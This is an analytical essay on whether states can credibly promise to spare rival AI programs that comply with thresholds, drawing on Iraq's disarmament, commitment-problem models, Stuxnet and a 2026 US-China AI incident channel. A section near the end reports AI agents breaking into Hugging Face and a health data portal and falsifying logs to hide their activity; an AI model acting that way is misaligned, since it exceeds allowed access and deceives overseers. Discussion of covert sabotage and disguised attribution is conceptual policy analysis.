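### What compliance reveals

A threatening state makes its promise before it knows everything compliance will reveal. Pauly argues that it therefore cannot be sure of its own future intentions. A disclosure may convince its leaders that they asked for too little or that the other side is too dishonest to bargain with, or it may strengthen officials who opposed the bargain. If the threatened state expects this, it may think confessing would only increase its chance of punishment.

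The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls a version of this problem the cheater's dilemma. A state that has broken the rules may want to come clean, but each admission gives its accusers more reason to suspect that it is still hiding something. In her account of Iraq, as Pauly describes it, officials also feared that new disclosures would anger the unpredictable Saddam Hussein, even when he had authorized them, so the fragmented bureaucracy struggled to carry out the policy of compliance. Pauly thinks this account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, since Iraq's fear of disclosure also depended on how foreign governments would respond.

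In a dispute over AI, inspectors might discover an undeclared training run, or find that a laboratory could get far more out of its chips than foreign analysts had assumed. The threatening state, which set its threshold without knowing this, might then lower it. Even an honest government could unknowingly make a false declaration if company managers who feared punishment at home hid a project from it.

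A state in this position has an incentive to admit only what others can already prove. Iraq largely did this for several years after the Gulf War.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Saddam recorded many meetings with his advisers, and American forces captured the recordings after the 2003 invasion. Pauly relies heavily on them. They are rare evidence of how leaders under threat talked in private, although advisers who were afraid of Saddam had reason to agree with him.

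Saddam doubted American restraint even before the Gulf War. In January 1991, as the United States prepared to drive his army out of Kuwait, he told Yemeni officials that Iraq had no guarantees if it withdrew. After the war, the United States was surprised by how far Iraq's nuclear program had progressed. In April 1991, the United Nations Security Council barred Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. It made relief from sanctions depend on cooperation with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Continued sanctions were a severe threat because Iraq had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war.

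Saddam first ordered the nuclear work to resume, then changed course and had Iraq's remaining stocks of banned weapons destroyed. He hid much of this from the inspectors. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons programs, advised him to declare only what foreign governments already knew. Iraq also got rid of records that could have proved what it had destroyed, which later made its denials hard to verify. Saddam let inspectors destroy eight buildings at Al-Atheer rather than admit that Iraqi scientists had worked on nuclear weapons there.

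Saddam Hussein expected sanctions to end quickly. By August 1991, he complained that he had given the Americans everything and had not received "even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, hoping for immediate relief, but the sanctions continued. In October 1994, Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait to force the Security Council to lift the sanctions, and backed down when this failed.

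The demands on Iraq were also linked, because the same sanctions covered its missiles and its chemical, biological and nuclear programs. In early 1995, when inspectors returned to the missile question, Saddam protested that reopening a closed file meant it had never been closed. France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions in stages, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament. Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's closest advisers, predicted that once Washington ran out of technical objections, it would keep the sanctions for political reasons. From Iraq's point of view, the United States would spoil any partial bargain with the rest of the Security Council.

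In August 1995, Kamil fled to Jordan and told inspectors about biological warheads and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War. Iraqi officials could no longer assume these secrets were safe, so they gathered documents and equipment from the weapons programs, left them at Kamil's chicken farm and tipped off the inspectors, trying to blame him. Pauly regards this as strong evidence that fear of revealing new information had held Iraq back. International support for sanctions had been weakening that summer, so a growing threat is a poor explanation for the sudden openness. However, the defection was a single event, and Iraq may have seen no point in denying what Kamil was about to expose.

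Iraq faced the cheater's dilemma, because its openness made its accusers more suspicious. In 2004, the CIA concluded that the material at the farm had been part of a genuine attempt to come clean, and that Iraq's main efforts at concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, however, American analysts took the material as proof that Iraq told the truth only when caught. UNSCOM opened an inquiry into how Iraq had hidden its weapons and asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces. Iraqi officials took these requests as a sign that the inspections were aimed at removing their government.

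American policy gave Iraq's leaders good reason to doubt that compliance would end the pressure on them. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright called for a change of government in Iraq and rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. In October 1998, Congress made removing Saddam Hussein official American policy. Iraq had by then stopped cooperating with the inspectors, who left in December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes.

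Cebul and colleagues quote Aziz telling UNSCOM during the inspections that "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again." He said this was true whether or not Iraq met UNSCOM's demands, because American motives were political. After the 1998 strikes, he said that sanctions had been enough and that having inspectors as well was too much.

Pauly finds that fears of this kind explain Iraq's behavior best between 1993 and 1998. Once the United States was openly seeking regime change, complying also meant that Saddam would lose power, which he most wanted to keep. Even a believable promise to spare him afterward would have been worth little to him.

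The same problem returned before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. President Bush had said publicly in April 2002 that Saddam had to go. In 2003 the political scientist Robert Jervis, quoted by Cebul and colleagues, criticized the administration for refusing to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he gave up the banned weapons. Jervis thought this weakened the American threat. In March 2003 the administration issued a final ultimatum that gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country. According to Pauly, Bush said privately that month that American forces would go in even if Saddam left.

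Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and they found it eager to supply evidence. Pauly acknowledges that his theory does not explain this eagerness, since by his account Iraq's leaders had little reason to think that compliance would save them. By then Iraq had no banned weapons programs left to give up, so its concession could not have been large.

There is also evidence that Saddam underestimated the danger. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist David Lake for the view that Saddam irrationally expected other powers to restrain the United States. At a meeting in December 1998, one of Saddam's vice presidents argued that the Americans would not invade. Saddam agreed that a full war was unlikely, although he expected bombing. If so, the threat failed partly because he did not fear it enough, and a clearer threat of invasion might have done more than a better promise.

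Cebul and colleagues nevertheless think it is clear that Saddam and his cabinet worried deeply about regime change throughout the 1990s. Saddam could have expected both that he would face sanctions and occasional bombing whatever he did and that other powers would prevent anything worse. Compliance would then have offered him little, and defiance would have seemed an acceptable risk. The recordings that Pauly quotes support the first expectation more often than the second. They cannot show how Saddam would have answered a believable promise to leave him in power, because he never received one.

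### Whether a compliant state is worth punishing

A common reply to these fears is that punishment also harms the state that inflicts it, so a state has no reason to punish a rival that has already given it what it wanted. Pauly notes that many theorists of bargaining and war assume this, which makes a threat's promise to spare a state that complies automatically believable.

The reply is persuasive for some attacks. An open missile strike on American or Chinese data centers would risk a war between nuclear powers, and a government would need a strong reason to take that risk against a rival that had met its demand. Pauly also expects promises between equals to be more reassuring than those of a strong state to a weak one, because each side can punish the other for cheating. Iraq had no comparable way to punish the United States for keeping the sanctions.

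The reply is much weaker for cheap attacks. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that almost everything in conventional warfare is expensive, but that some ways of attacking AI targets would need very little investment. He also thinks some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to risk nuclear retaliation. A threatening state that could quietly corrupt a rival's training run might do so for a small gain, such as a few months' delay. Its main risk would be discovery.

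The reply also assumes that punishing takes effort while holding back takes none. Once a punishment has started, ending it may take more effort than continuing it. Pauly quotes a former State Department official, Lee Feinstein, who said a hostile Congress would have attacked the Clinton administration for drastically loosening sanctions on Iraq. Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, thought lifting them was politically impossible for American leaders. Some American officials also saw benefits in leaving them in place. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser during the Gulf War, said in 2003 that the sanctions had worked in the sense that Saddam never rebuilt his conventional army.

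Controls on chip exports could also stay in place after a rival complied. A government might impose them to keep the rival below a threshold, then find that its legislature liked them for other reasons, such as slowing the rival's economy or armed forces. The controls would continue by default, and lifting them would take a political fight.

Preparing for an attack can create pressure to carry it out. In early 2003, the Pentagon told the White House that its troops near Iraq could not remain at high readiness through the hot summer, so any war would be better fought in the spring. A state with hidden access to a rival's data centers could face similar pressure, because the rival might discover the access or close it with a routine software update. If the threatening state expected to lose its access soon, it would have to either use it against a program that had complied or give up the means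 of enforcing its threat later.

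## How shifts in power and changes of government wear down the promise

A government can mean its promise, control its allies, keep AI separate from its other disputes and learn nothing alarming from inspections, and still attack a program that has complied. The balance of power between states shifts and governments change, so a promise that one government thought worth keeping may not seem so to its successor, or to the same government a few years later.

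### The commitment problem

Scholars of war call this the commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One reason he gave is that no higher authority can hold states to a settlement. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to demand more later, but once it is strong it will have good reason to break that promise. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight now, while its chances are better.

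In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell worked out when such bargaining fails. The rising state would like to buy off its rival, but it can offer only what it has today, because the rival would not believe promises about later years. If the coming shift in power is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting, nothing the rising state can offer today is enough. Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that this can happen even between states that know everything about each other's motives and capabilities, so better intelligence would not solve it.

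Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that states usually become stronger by choosing to invest in arms. A rival that can see the investment can threaten to attack, which may be enough to stop the state from arming. War is most likely when the investment is hard to see. This is encouraging for a threat against AI recursion, provided that compliant programs are open to inspection. But a program can also grow stronger through advances made elsewhere, which no threat against its government can deter.

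Pauly distinguishes the commitment problem in this older sense from the fear of being punished immediately after complying. He thinks the immediate fear usually matters more to a state under threat. A government that fears for the distant future may still accept a bargain that protects it for now, while one that expects an attack next month even if it complies has nothing to gain from accepting. With AI, the two fears may be closer together in time, because a balance of power that once took decades to shift could change within a few years.

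### When a strike pays

The threatening state has its own calculation to make. Let S be everything that depends on its power relative to the threatened state, such as its security and its influence. Let d be the share of S that it expects to lose if it leaves a compliant program alone. A strike costs C, which covers the operation and any retaliation. It also costs R, which is the value of the bargain that the strike would destroy plus the damage to the state's reputation for keeping its word. The threatening state gains by striking a compliant program when

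d × S > C + R

With S = 100, C = 6 and R = 8, a strike costs 14. If d is 0.1, sparing the program costs the threatening state only 10, so it keeps its promise. If d is 0.2, sparing the program costs 20, so it strikes. The turning point is d = 0.14. (All the numbers in these examples are illustrative.)

The expected loss, d, is the chance of a crossing multiplied by the share of S the threatening state would lose. If that state thinks it would lose half of S, then d is 0.1 when it puts the chance of a crossing at 20 percent and 0.2 at 40 percent. A new intelligence report or a change of advisers could double its estimate of that chance even if the threatened state did nothing differently.

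A state weighing a strike should count only the loss that the strike would prevent. MIRI's point that sabotage tends to delay AI projects rather than end them therefore favors restraint. If a strike would avert only half of an expected loss of 20, the threatening state would gain 10 from striking and does better to hold back.

Under this rule, a threat and a promise can both be believable. A state that crosses the threshold has already broken the bargain, so the threatening state gives up little or none of R by attacking and will strike once d × S exceeds C alone. With these numbers, it strikes a program that has crossed at any d above 0.06, but a compliant one only above 0.14. Between those values, it has reason both to carry out the threat and to keep the promise. If R were zero, it would have no more reason to spare a compliant program than an equally dangerous one that had broken the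 rules.

A government's reasons for keeping a promise can weaken as its power grows. Patell and Guest study a related promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. States normally keep their word partly because they will have to deal with one another again, and Patell and Guest suspect that a state with an overwhelming lead in AI would care much less about this. They add that if AI brought enormous economic growth, sums that seem large today could seem trivial. They doubt that reputation would stop mattering entirely, but think it would probably matter too little to make a promise credible by itself.

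The same reasoning applies to a government that promises to spare a rival's program while its own pulls ahead. If R falls from 8 to 2, the turning point falls from 0.14 to 0.08, and a government that would have held back at d = 0.1 now strikes. A very large lead would also lower d, since a rival that far behind could do less harm. The temptation to strike may therefore be strongest for a government that expects such a lead but does not yet have it.

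### Progress without a breach

A program that stops below the threshold keeps its chips, staff and data. As researchers elsewhere find better methods, the same chips can do more each year. If the threatening state's own program improves at the same speed, the balance between the two may not change. But the threatened state would need less time to go from permitted work to a recursion, so the threatening state would have less warning. Its estimate of d could rise even though inspectors found no violation.

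Suppose d starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.02 a year. It reaches the turning point of 0.14 after two years, and in the third year the threatening state does better to strike. Leaders of the threatened state who can do this sum will doubt the promise from the start, even if they are sure their rival means it. They may plan to comply for two years and then cross in secret. The threatening state can anticipate that plan, which gives it a reason to strike in the second year, so the bargain can unravel from the end.

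How fast d would rise depends on the pace of AI progress. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in 2025 that companies' decisions were changing the competitive balance within weeks and months rather than years. He expected the pace to quicken as AI contributed more to innovation. Patell and Guest wrote in February 2026 that AI systems were already helping to develop later ones, and Amodei's warning of September 2026 described the same trend. These observers are informed, but none of them measured how quickly a program held below a threshold would drift toward it. If they are right about the general pace, a threshold could be out of date within a year or two after it was announced.

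The threatening state might redraw the threshold instead of striking. If it had limited the number of advanced chips in any one data center, it would have to lower that number as methods improved to hold the permitted capability constant. It could honestly say that its demand had not changed, but the threatened state would see a demand for a further concession, Schelling's second mile. Brundage wants threats tied to well-defined standards with clearly specified triggers, so that enforcement does not look like a preemptive attack. With a precise trigger, the threatened state would know what it could safely do, but the threatening state would have a growing reason to abandon a number fixed today.

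Concessions can also make the next demand harder to refuse. Pauly notes that when Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it lost its border fortifications along with the territory. Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, made a trade deal with the United States in 1876, and its sugar growers came to depend on American buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, the United States used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

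An AI agreement could create a similar dependence. Brundage suggests that governments make access to the newest chips and to large-scale cloud computing conditional on meeting safety and security standards, and that suppliers might switch off hardware remotely after a confirmed violation. A state that built its compliant program on such chips would have good reason to keep the rules, but would find it hard to resist if the supplier's government later tightened them.

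### Small risks over many years

A promise to spare a compliant program has to hold every year, so even a small yearly risk adds up. If the threatening state has a 5 percent chance of breaking its promise in any year, the chance that it keeps the promise for seven years is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent.

| Chance of a breach each year | Within 3 years | Within 7 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
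| 2 percent | 6 percent | 13 percent | 26 percent |
| 5 percent | 14 percent | 30 percent | 54 percent |
| 10 percent | 27 percent | 52 percent | 79 percent |

In the earlier example of the compliance inequality, leaders who put the chance of sabotage after crossing at 0.7 complied as long as the chance after complying was no higher than 0.4. If the yearly risk after complying is 5 percent, the cumulative chance of sabotage passes 0.4 in the tenth year. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk's effect on compliance, because a state that suffers sabotage in the tenth year has already used its program for nine.

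The table also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, but the threatened state should lower its estimate of that risk after years of restraint by its rival. Suppose its leaders think the rival is equally likely to be fully reliable or to have a 10 percent chance of breaking the promise each year. They would put the first year's risk at 5 percent. After seven years without an attack, they should put the chance that the rival is reliable at about two-thirds and the next year's risk at about 3 percent. A steady shift in power would tend to raise the yearly risk instead.

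Patell and Guest point out that a promise of restraint may not have to last forever. The state relying on it might expect to catch up, or to gain some other advantage that makes an attack less attractive, and would need the promise only until then. By the table, a yearly risk of 10 percent over three years is easier to accept than a yearly risk of 5 percent over seven.

Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in a long period in which states are unsure how close their rivals are to AGI, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. A shorter period would leave fewer years in which a promise could fail. But Brundage regards the speed of the race as a danger in itself, and if faster progress raised the yearly risk of failure from 5 to 10 percent, a promise would be nearly as likely to fail in three fast years as in seven slow ones.

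### Governments that did not make the promise

Patell and Guest call the effect of growing power on a promise the power shift problem, and distinguish it from the type shift problem, in which a state's aims change. Standard models of how states signal their intentions assume that a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. In practice, new officials take over, and the aims of those who remain can change. The prospect of dominance could make leaders more aggressive, and no official has yet held the kind of power that an overwhelming lead in AI might bring. Years of restraint, as in the example above, are informative only if the government that showed the restraint is still much the same.

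Elections make such changes predictable. Pauly notes that an approaching change of government raises the fear that the next one will renege. He suggests that democracies with large partisan swings may find it especially hard to make believable promises, though he leaves this for others to test. A new government may have opposed the bargain and may think that breaking it would damage its predecessor's reputation more than its own. With S = 100, C = 6 and d = 0.1, a government that puts R at 8 spares the program, but a successor that puts R at 3 strikes it.

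The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran under one president and tried to revive it under the next. In 2021, Iranian negotiators asked for a written commitment that no later American government would leave again. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make." Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, complained that the Americans themselves said they could give no guarantee.

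The risk from changes of government is concentrated in the months after each change. Suppose the threatening state changes government twice in seven years, and each time there is a 15 percent chance that the new leaders will break the promise. The chance that the promise is broken within the seven years is then about 28 percent, close to the result for a steady risk of 5 percent a year. A threatened state could prepare by dispersing its chips or adding defenses before an election, but its rival might take those preparations for a breach.

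Countries without competitive elections have the same problem, but it is less predictable. A ruler can change his mind at any time, and outsiders may know little about who will succeed him or what the successor wants. If a more aggressive government comes to power in the threatened state, the threatening state may also raise its estimate of d immediately, even though the program has not changed.

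### Equal rivals and weaker states

Pauly calls bargains between equals mutually renegable, because either side can answer a breach in kind. The prospect of retaliation raises C for the threatening state, which makes its promise easier to believe. Suppose a rival would answer a breach half the time by sabotaging the threatening state's data centers, causing a loss of 20 for that state. This adds 10 to C and raises the turning point for attacking a compliant program from 0.14 to 0.24, so a compliant program with a d of 0.2 is now safe.

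The same ability protects a state that cheats. The turning point for attacking a program that has crossed the threshold also rises by 0.10, from 0.06 to 0.16, so the threatening state no longer punishes some violations that it once would have. Equality therefore strengthens the promise but weakens the threat, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma in reverse.

The United States and China fit the case of equals best. Both have nuclear weapons, and in the collection by Kreps and colleagues Fearon argues that reaching AGI first would be unlikely to free either country from the other's nuclear deterrent. To escape it, a country would need AI to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would depend on thousands of steps working together in an operation nobody could test in advance. The defender could add decoys,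 hide weapons or find other ways to deliver them. Even with brilliant designs for new weapons, a country would still have to build them and train its military to use them, which would give a rival time to respond.

If the leaders of both countries accepted this, they would have little reason to attack each other's compliant programs, because d would be small. They would also have less reason to attack programs that crossed the threshold, so the argument that makes the promise believable also weakens the threat. Fearon allows that an early lead in AI could help a state take territory less vital to its rival, and gives the example of China trying to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Leaders may also believe more is at stake than Fearon does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war becomes more plausible if states believe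 AGI would bring domination and their rivals cannot credibly promise not to use it that way.

The United States and China may not stay equal in AI. Patell and Guest think a small American lead could compound into a much larger one. China would still have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them over a corrupted training run would be hard to believe. Retaliation in kind is a more plausible deterrent to limited attacks, but it works only while each side can reach the other's projects and do comparable damage.

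Third countries with smaller programs have much less to retaliate with. Cebul and colleagues note that the United States can do great harm almost anywhere with relative impunity, except to other nuclear-armed states and the few countries they protect. An ally of a nuclear power has some protection from that power's rivals, but little against its protector's own demands.

A smaller program is somewhat safer because it is less of a threat. If d is only 0.05, the threatening state loses 5 by leaving the program alone and 14 by striking, so it spares the program. But it may also lose less by striking a weak state. If it loses 1 in the operation, and the bargain and reputation at risk are worth 3, the total is 4, and it does better by striking. The smaller state's safety then depends on how much its rival values its own reputation with other governments.

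Cebul and colleagues also cite Todd Sechser's finding that states more often resist threats from a country that is nearby, has a history of aggression toward them or can project power over long distances. Sechser takes this as a sign that they fear further demands, though he acknowledges that his data cannot prove it. Distance would offer little reassurance against cyberattacks. A third country might also have to rely on promises from both Washington and Beijing. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of breaking its promise in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within seven years would be about 51 percent.

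## Secret sabotage and broken promises that no one can prove

In the earlier example, a strike on a compliant program was worth making when d × S exceeded C + R. R stood for the loss of the bargain and the damage to the attacker's reputation for keeping its word. The attacker suffers these losses only if the victim or other governments find out who was responsible. A government that can sabotage a program in secret may therefore expect to keep both the bargain and its reputation.

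Let t be the chance that others trace a secret strike to its author. Breaking the promise then costs t × R on average instead of R. With S = 100, C = 6 and R = 8, the turning point for attacking a compliant program was a d of 0.14. If t is 0.25, the expected cost of breaking the promise falls from 8 to 2, and the turning point falls to 0.08. A government that puts d at 0.1 would therefore keep its promise if it had to strike openly and break it if it could strike in secret. (These numbers are illustrative, like the others in this section.)

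Attacking a program that has crossed the threshold breaks no promise, so the turning point for that attack stays at 0.06. The range of d in which a government has reason both to punish crossing and to spare compliant programs therefore shrinks from 0.06–0.14 if it attacks openly to 0.06–0.08 if it attacks secretly.

Secrecy also lowers the risk of retaliation, which is part of C. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they think this might deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. That threat would worry a government less if it were confident that nobody could identify it, so deniable tools make the assurance dilemma worse.

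### What Iran believed was happening at Natanz

The Stuxnet worm's attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz shows how long sabotage can pass for bad luck. In the New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), David Sanger described it as a joint American and Israeli operation, based on interviews with officials who took part or knew of it. Neither government has officially accepted responsibility.

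By Sanger's account, the planners wanted the damage to look like a series of accidents, and centrifuges began to fail in 2008. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering and incompetence, and dismissed some of their staff. When a few machines failed, they also shut down whole groups of 164 to look for signs of sabotage, but they did not find the cause.

The worm came to light only after it had spread beyond the plant. In June 2010, a Belarusian security company found it on a customer's computers in Iran, and over the following months outside analysts worked out that it was designed to damage centrifuges. In November 2010, about two years after the first failures, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that software had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Iranian officials may have known the cause before they admitted it.

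Iran was then defying UN Security Council demands to stop enriching uranium, so the attackers were not breaking a promise to spare a compliant program. But a state that had complied would have had the same difficulty discovering an attack, and the attacker's reputation would have suffered no damage during those two years.

Sabotage of AI training might come to light sooner. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference well before the run ended, if not immediately. But a developer can see that a run has gone wrong without knowing whether anyone caused it. MIRI also asks why there has been no visible sabotage of AI projects so far, beyond export controls. The lack of public evidence is only weakly reassuring, because there was no public evidence of Stuxnet before June 2010 either.

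### How ordinary faults can destroy trust

A government can also make the opposite mistake and see sabotage where there is none. Suppose the leaders of a compliant state think there is a 5 percent chance that their rival is secretly sabotaging their program, and that a serious failure, such as the collapse of a large training run, is twice as likely if sabotage is under way. If they follow Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability using new evidence, they will double their estimate of the odds of sabotage after each failure.

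| Serious failures in a row | Odds of sabotage | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5 percent |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 10 percent |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17 percent |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 30 percent |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 46 percent |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | 63 percent |

The rival may have done nothing. In the original example of the compliance inequality, leaders who put p at 0.7 complied as long as q was no higher than 0.4. If p stays the same and they expect to lose their program to secret sabotage, the fourth failure is enough to make them cross.

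Leaders who are more suspicious of their rival need fewer failures to conclude that sabotage is as likely as not. A government that remembers Stuxnet and initially puts the probability of sabotage at 20 percent reaches 50 percent after two failures.

The calculation treats each failure as separate evidence. If one defective batch of chips caused all five, the later failures add little evidence beyond the first, and leaders who double the odds each time will become far too suspicious. They should also count the runs that succeed. Suppose a fifth of runs fail without sabotage and two-fifths fail with it. Each success then multiplies the odds of sabotage by three-quarters, so about twelve successes cancel out five failures.

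Over time, this should lead the state to the truth if its leaders know how often runs fail on their own. They may not know this when their engineers are using new chips or training at a new scale. If the ordinary failure rate has risen to 40 percent and they still assume it is 20 percent, ordinary failures will look like sabotage even if the rival has kept its promise. After 12 failures in 30 runs, they would put the chance of sabotage at about 55 percent.

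A cautious saboteur, by contrast, might draw little suspicion. If its interference made serious failures only 1.2 times as likely, five failures in a row would raise the leaders' estimate of the chance of sabotage from 5 percent to about 12 percent. A government that breaks its promise carefully can therefore end up more trusted than one that keeps its promise but whose rival has several failures by chance.

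### Access that a rival cannot prove it has given up

Sabotage through computer networks usually depends on access gained beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja write that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects, and that military cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on AI data centers, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. A state should therefore expect foreign agencies to look for a way into its program even while it complies.

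If the threatening state promised to withdraw from the other state's networks, the threatened state could not confirm that it had. Inspectors can watch workers cut apart a missile that a country has given up, but access to a network may consist of a stolen password or knowledge of a software flaw, and its holder can keep a copy. The threatening state could hand over a list of every system it had entered, but the threatened state could not tell whether the list was complete. Searching its own networks and finding nothing would not prove that the access was gone, as the Iranian searches at Natanz show.

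Even a sincere government would hesitate to provide such a list, because the list would reveal methods that its agencies use against other targets. The government might also lose its view of the program, since the same access can serve for both spying and sabotage. Without that view, it might grow more nervous and more likely to strike by mistake. Inspections could fill the gap, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect verification to supplement espionage and sabotage, not replace them. If they are right, a compliant state would have inspectors in its data centers and probably foreign intruders in its networks.

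### Whether deterrence by sabotage needs attribution

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because attribution is clear, a feature MAIM lacks. A country under nuclear attack knows whom to strike in return. They argue that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, communication patterns and ways of operating, which would make denial much easier. They think attribution might even be impossible if autonomous AI systems carried out an attack under a dispersed command structure. Their examples concern AI-enabled attacks in general, but a government could use the same techniques to sabotage a rival's AI project.

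Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it succeeds, so it "doesn't depend on attribution." The risk of sabotage can deter a state even if no one could trace the attack.

This is a good answer where the threat is concerned. A government thinking of starting an intelligence recursion needs to know only whether someone would wreck it, not which rival would.

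Knowing who carried out an attack matters a great deal to a state relying on a promise, because each government's promise covers only its own conduct. If a compliant program suffers an attack that nobody can trace, its leaders cannot tell whether the government that reassured them lied or another power acted, or whether to trust either of them next year. Secrecy therefore protects the reputation for restraint of a government that lied, and may damage that of an honest one.

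Part of the threat also depends on the victim recognizing sabotage, even if it cannot name the culprit. Hendrycks and Khoja write that when other communication has failed, early escalations "act as a message that a line has been crossed." Iranian managers who blamed their own engineers did not get that message. A state that mistakes sabotage for a hardware fault will not know it is being warned to turn back.

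Hendrycks and Khoja could make a better case by arguing that a threatening state has reason to leave compliant programs alone even if it does not fear exposure. If compliant programs failed mysteriously as often as forbidden ones, no state would have a reason to comply, and the saboteur would have undermined its own threat. The victim could also shut out inspectors, harden its data centers or cross the threshold on suspicion alone. The inspections and continuing talks that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would show rivals that a compliant program was not dangerous, which would lower d and give them less reason to attack it.

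This argument is persuasive when sabotage is heavy or repeated. It is weaker for a single corrupted training run, which in the example raises the victim's suspicion only from 5 to 10 percent. A government could gain a few months that way with little risk of losing the bargain. When several states make the same threat, a state that cheats makes complying less valuable but bears only part of the resulting harm. A victim that acts on suspicion will also sometimes punish a government that kept its word, which reduces that government's incentive to keep it.

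### AI agents that act without orders

Intrusions by AI agents in 2026 have given governments another explanation to consider. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, the records investigators normally rely on.

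Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In both cases the public learned whose agents were responsible, so attribution was possible despite Wildeford and Delaney's fears, but falsified logs would make it harder.

A compliant state that finds an intruder in its networks now has more reason to doubt that a foreign government sent it, because a company's runaway AI agents could be responsible. That doubt could keep the state from wrongly concluding that a rival has broken its promise. It also gives a saboteur an excuse, because a government could let others blame its own operation on a domestic company's agents. To check, a government would need that company's records and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

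### Renouncing secret attacks and investigating failures together

A threatening state could promise not to act covertly against compliant programs and to give a warning before any open action. It could still use secret means against a program that crossed the threshold. The promise would make a breach harder to excuse, because any operation against a compliant program that others traced back to the state would plainly break it. Without the promise, a government caught corrupting a training run might describe the act as a mild warning on the escalation ladder.

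The pledge would do little to help others trace an operation, though. Even if the pledge doubled R from 8 to 16 while t stayed at 0.25, the turning point for a secret strike would rise only from 0.08 to 0.10. Leaks would help more. Sanger learned about Stuxnet from people who knew about it, and any large operation has many such people. But his article appeared about four years after the first centrifuges failed, and a leader who expects to leave office before such a story appears has less reason to worry.

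Joint inquiry into failures would help more because it would give the threatened state better evidence. After a serious failure, the threatened state could ask the government that made the promise, or a neutral technical team, to help find the cause. Suppose such a team finds an ordinary cause for 80 percent of innocent failures and mistakenly finds one for 20 percent of sabotaged runs. After a first failure, the leaders put the chance of sabotage at 10 percent. If the team finds an ordinary cause, their estimate falls to about 3 percent, which is lower than before the failure. If it finds none, their estimate rises to about 30 percent.

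An inquiry would therefore protect a government that had kept its promise and increase suspicion of one that had broken it. It would also make false accusations harder. Without an inquiry, a state that wanted to escape its obligations could blame an ordinary fault on its rival, and nobody could disprove the accusation.

The threatened state would have to let outsiders examine failed equipment and logs, which could reveal commercial secrets and weaknesses in its defenses. A rival that had caused the failure could learn how close its victim had come to catching it. A neutral team would reduce these risks, but both governments would have to trust it. The team would mainly be useful for clearing countries wrongly suspected of sabotage, for example by finding a defective chip. It would have more trouble naming a culprit, since a skilled attacker could leave evidence pointing to another country.

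### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), called it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents," where SI stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI. A Chinese government statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) made the same commitment but kept the term AI. Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

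Neither statement explained what would count as an incident or how quickly one side would have to notify the other. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. On November 19, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* that officials still had to settle the channel's details.

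The Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, although the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterward that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. As of late November, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

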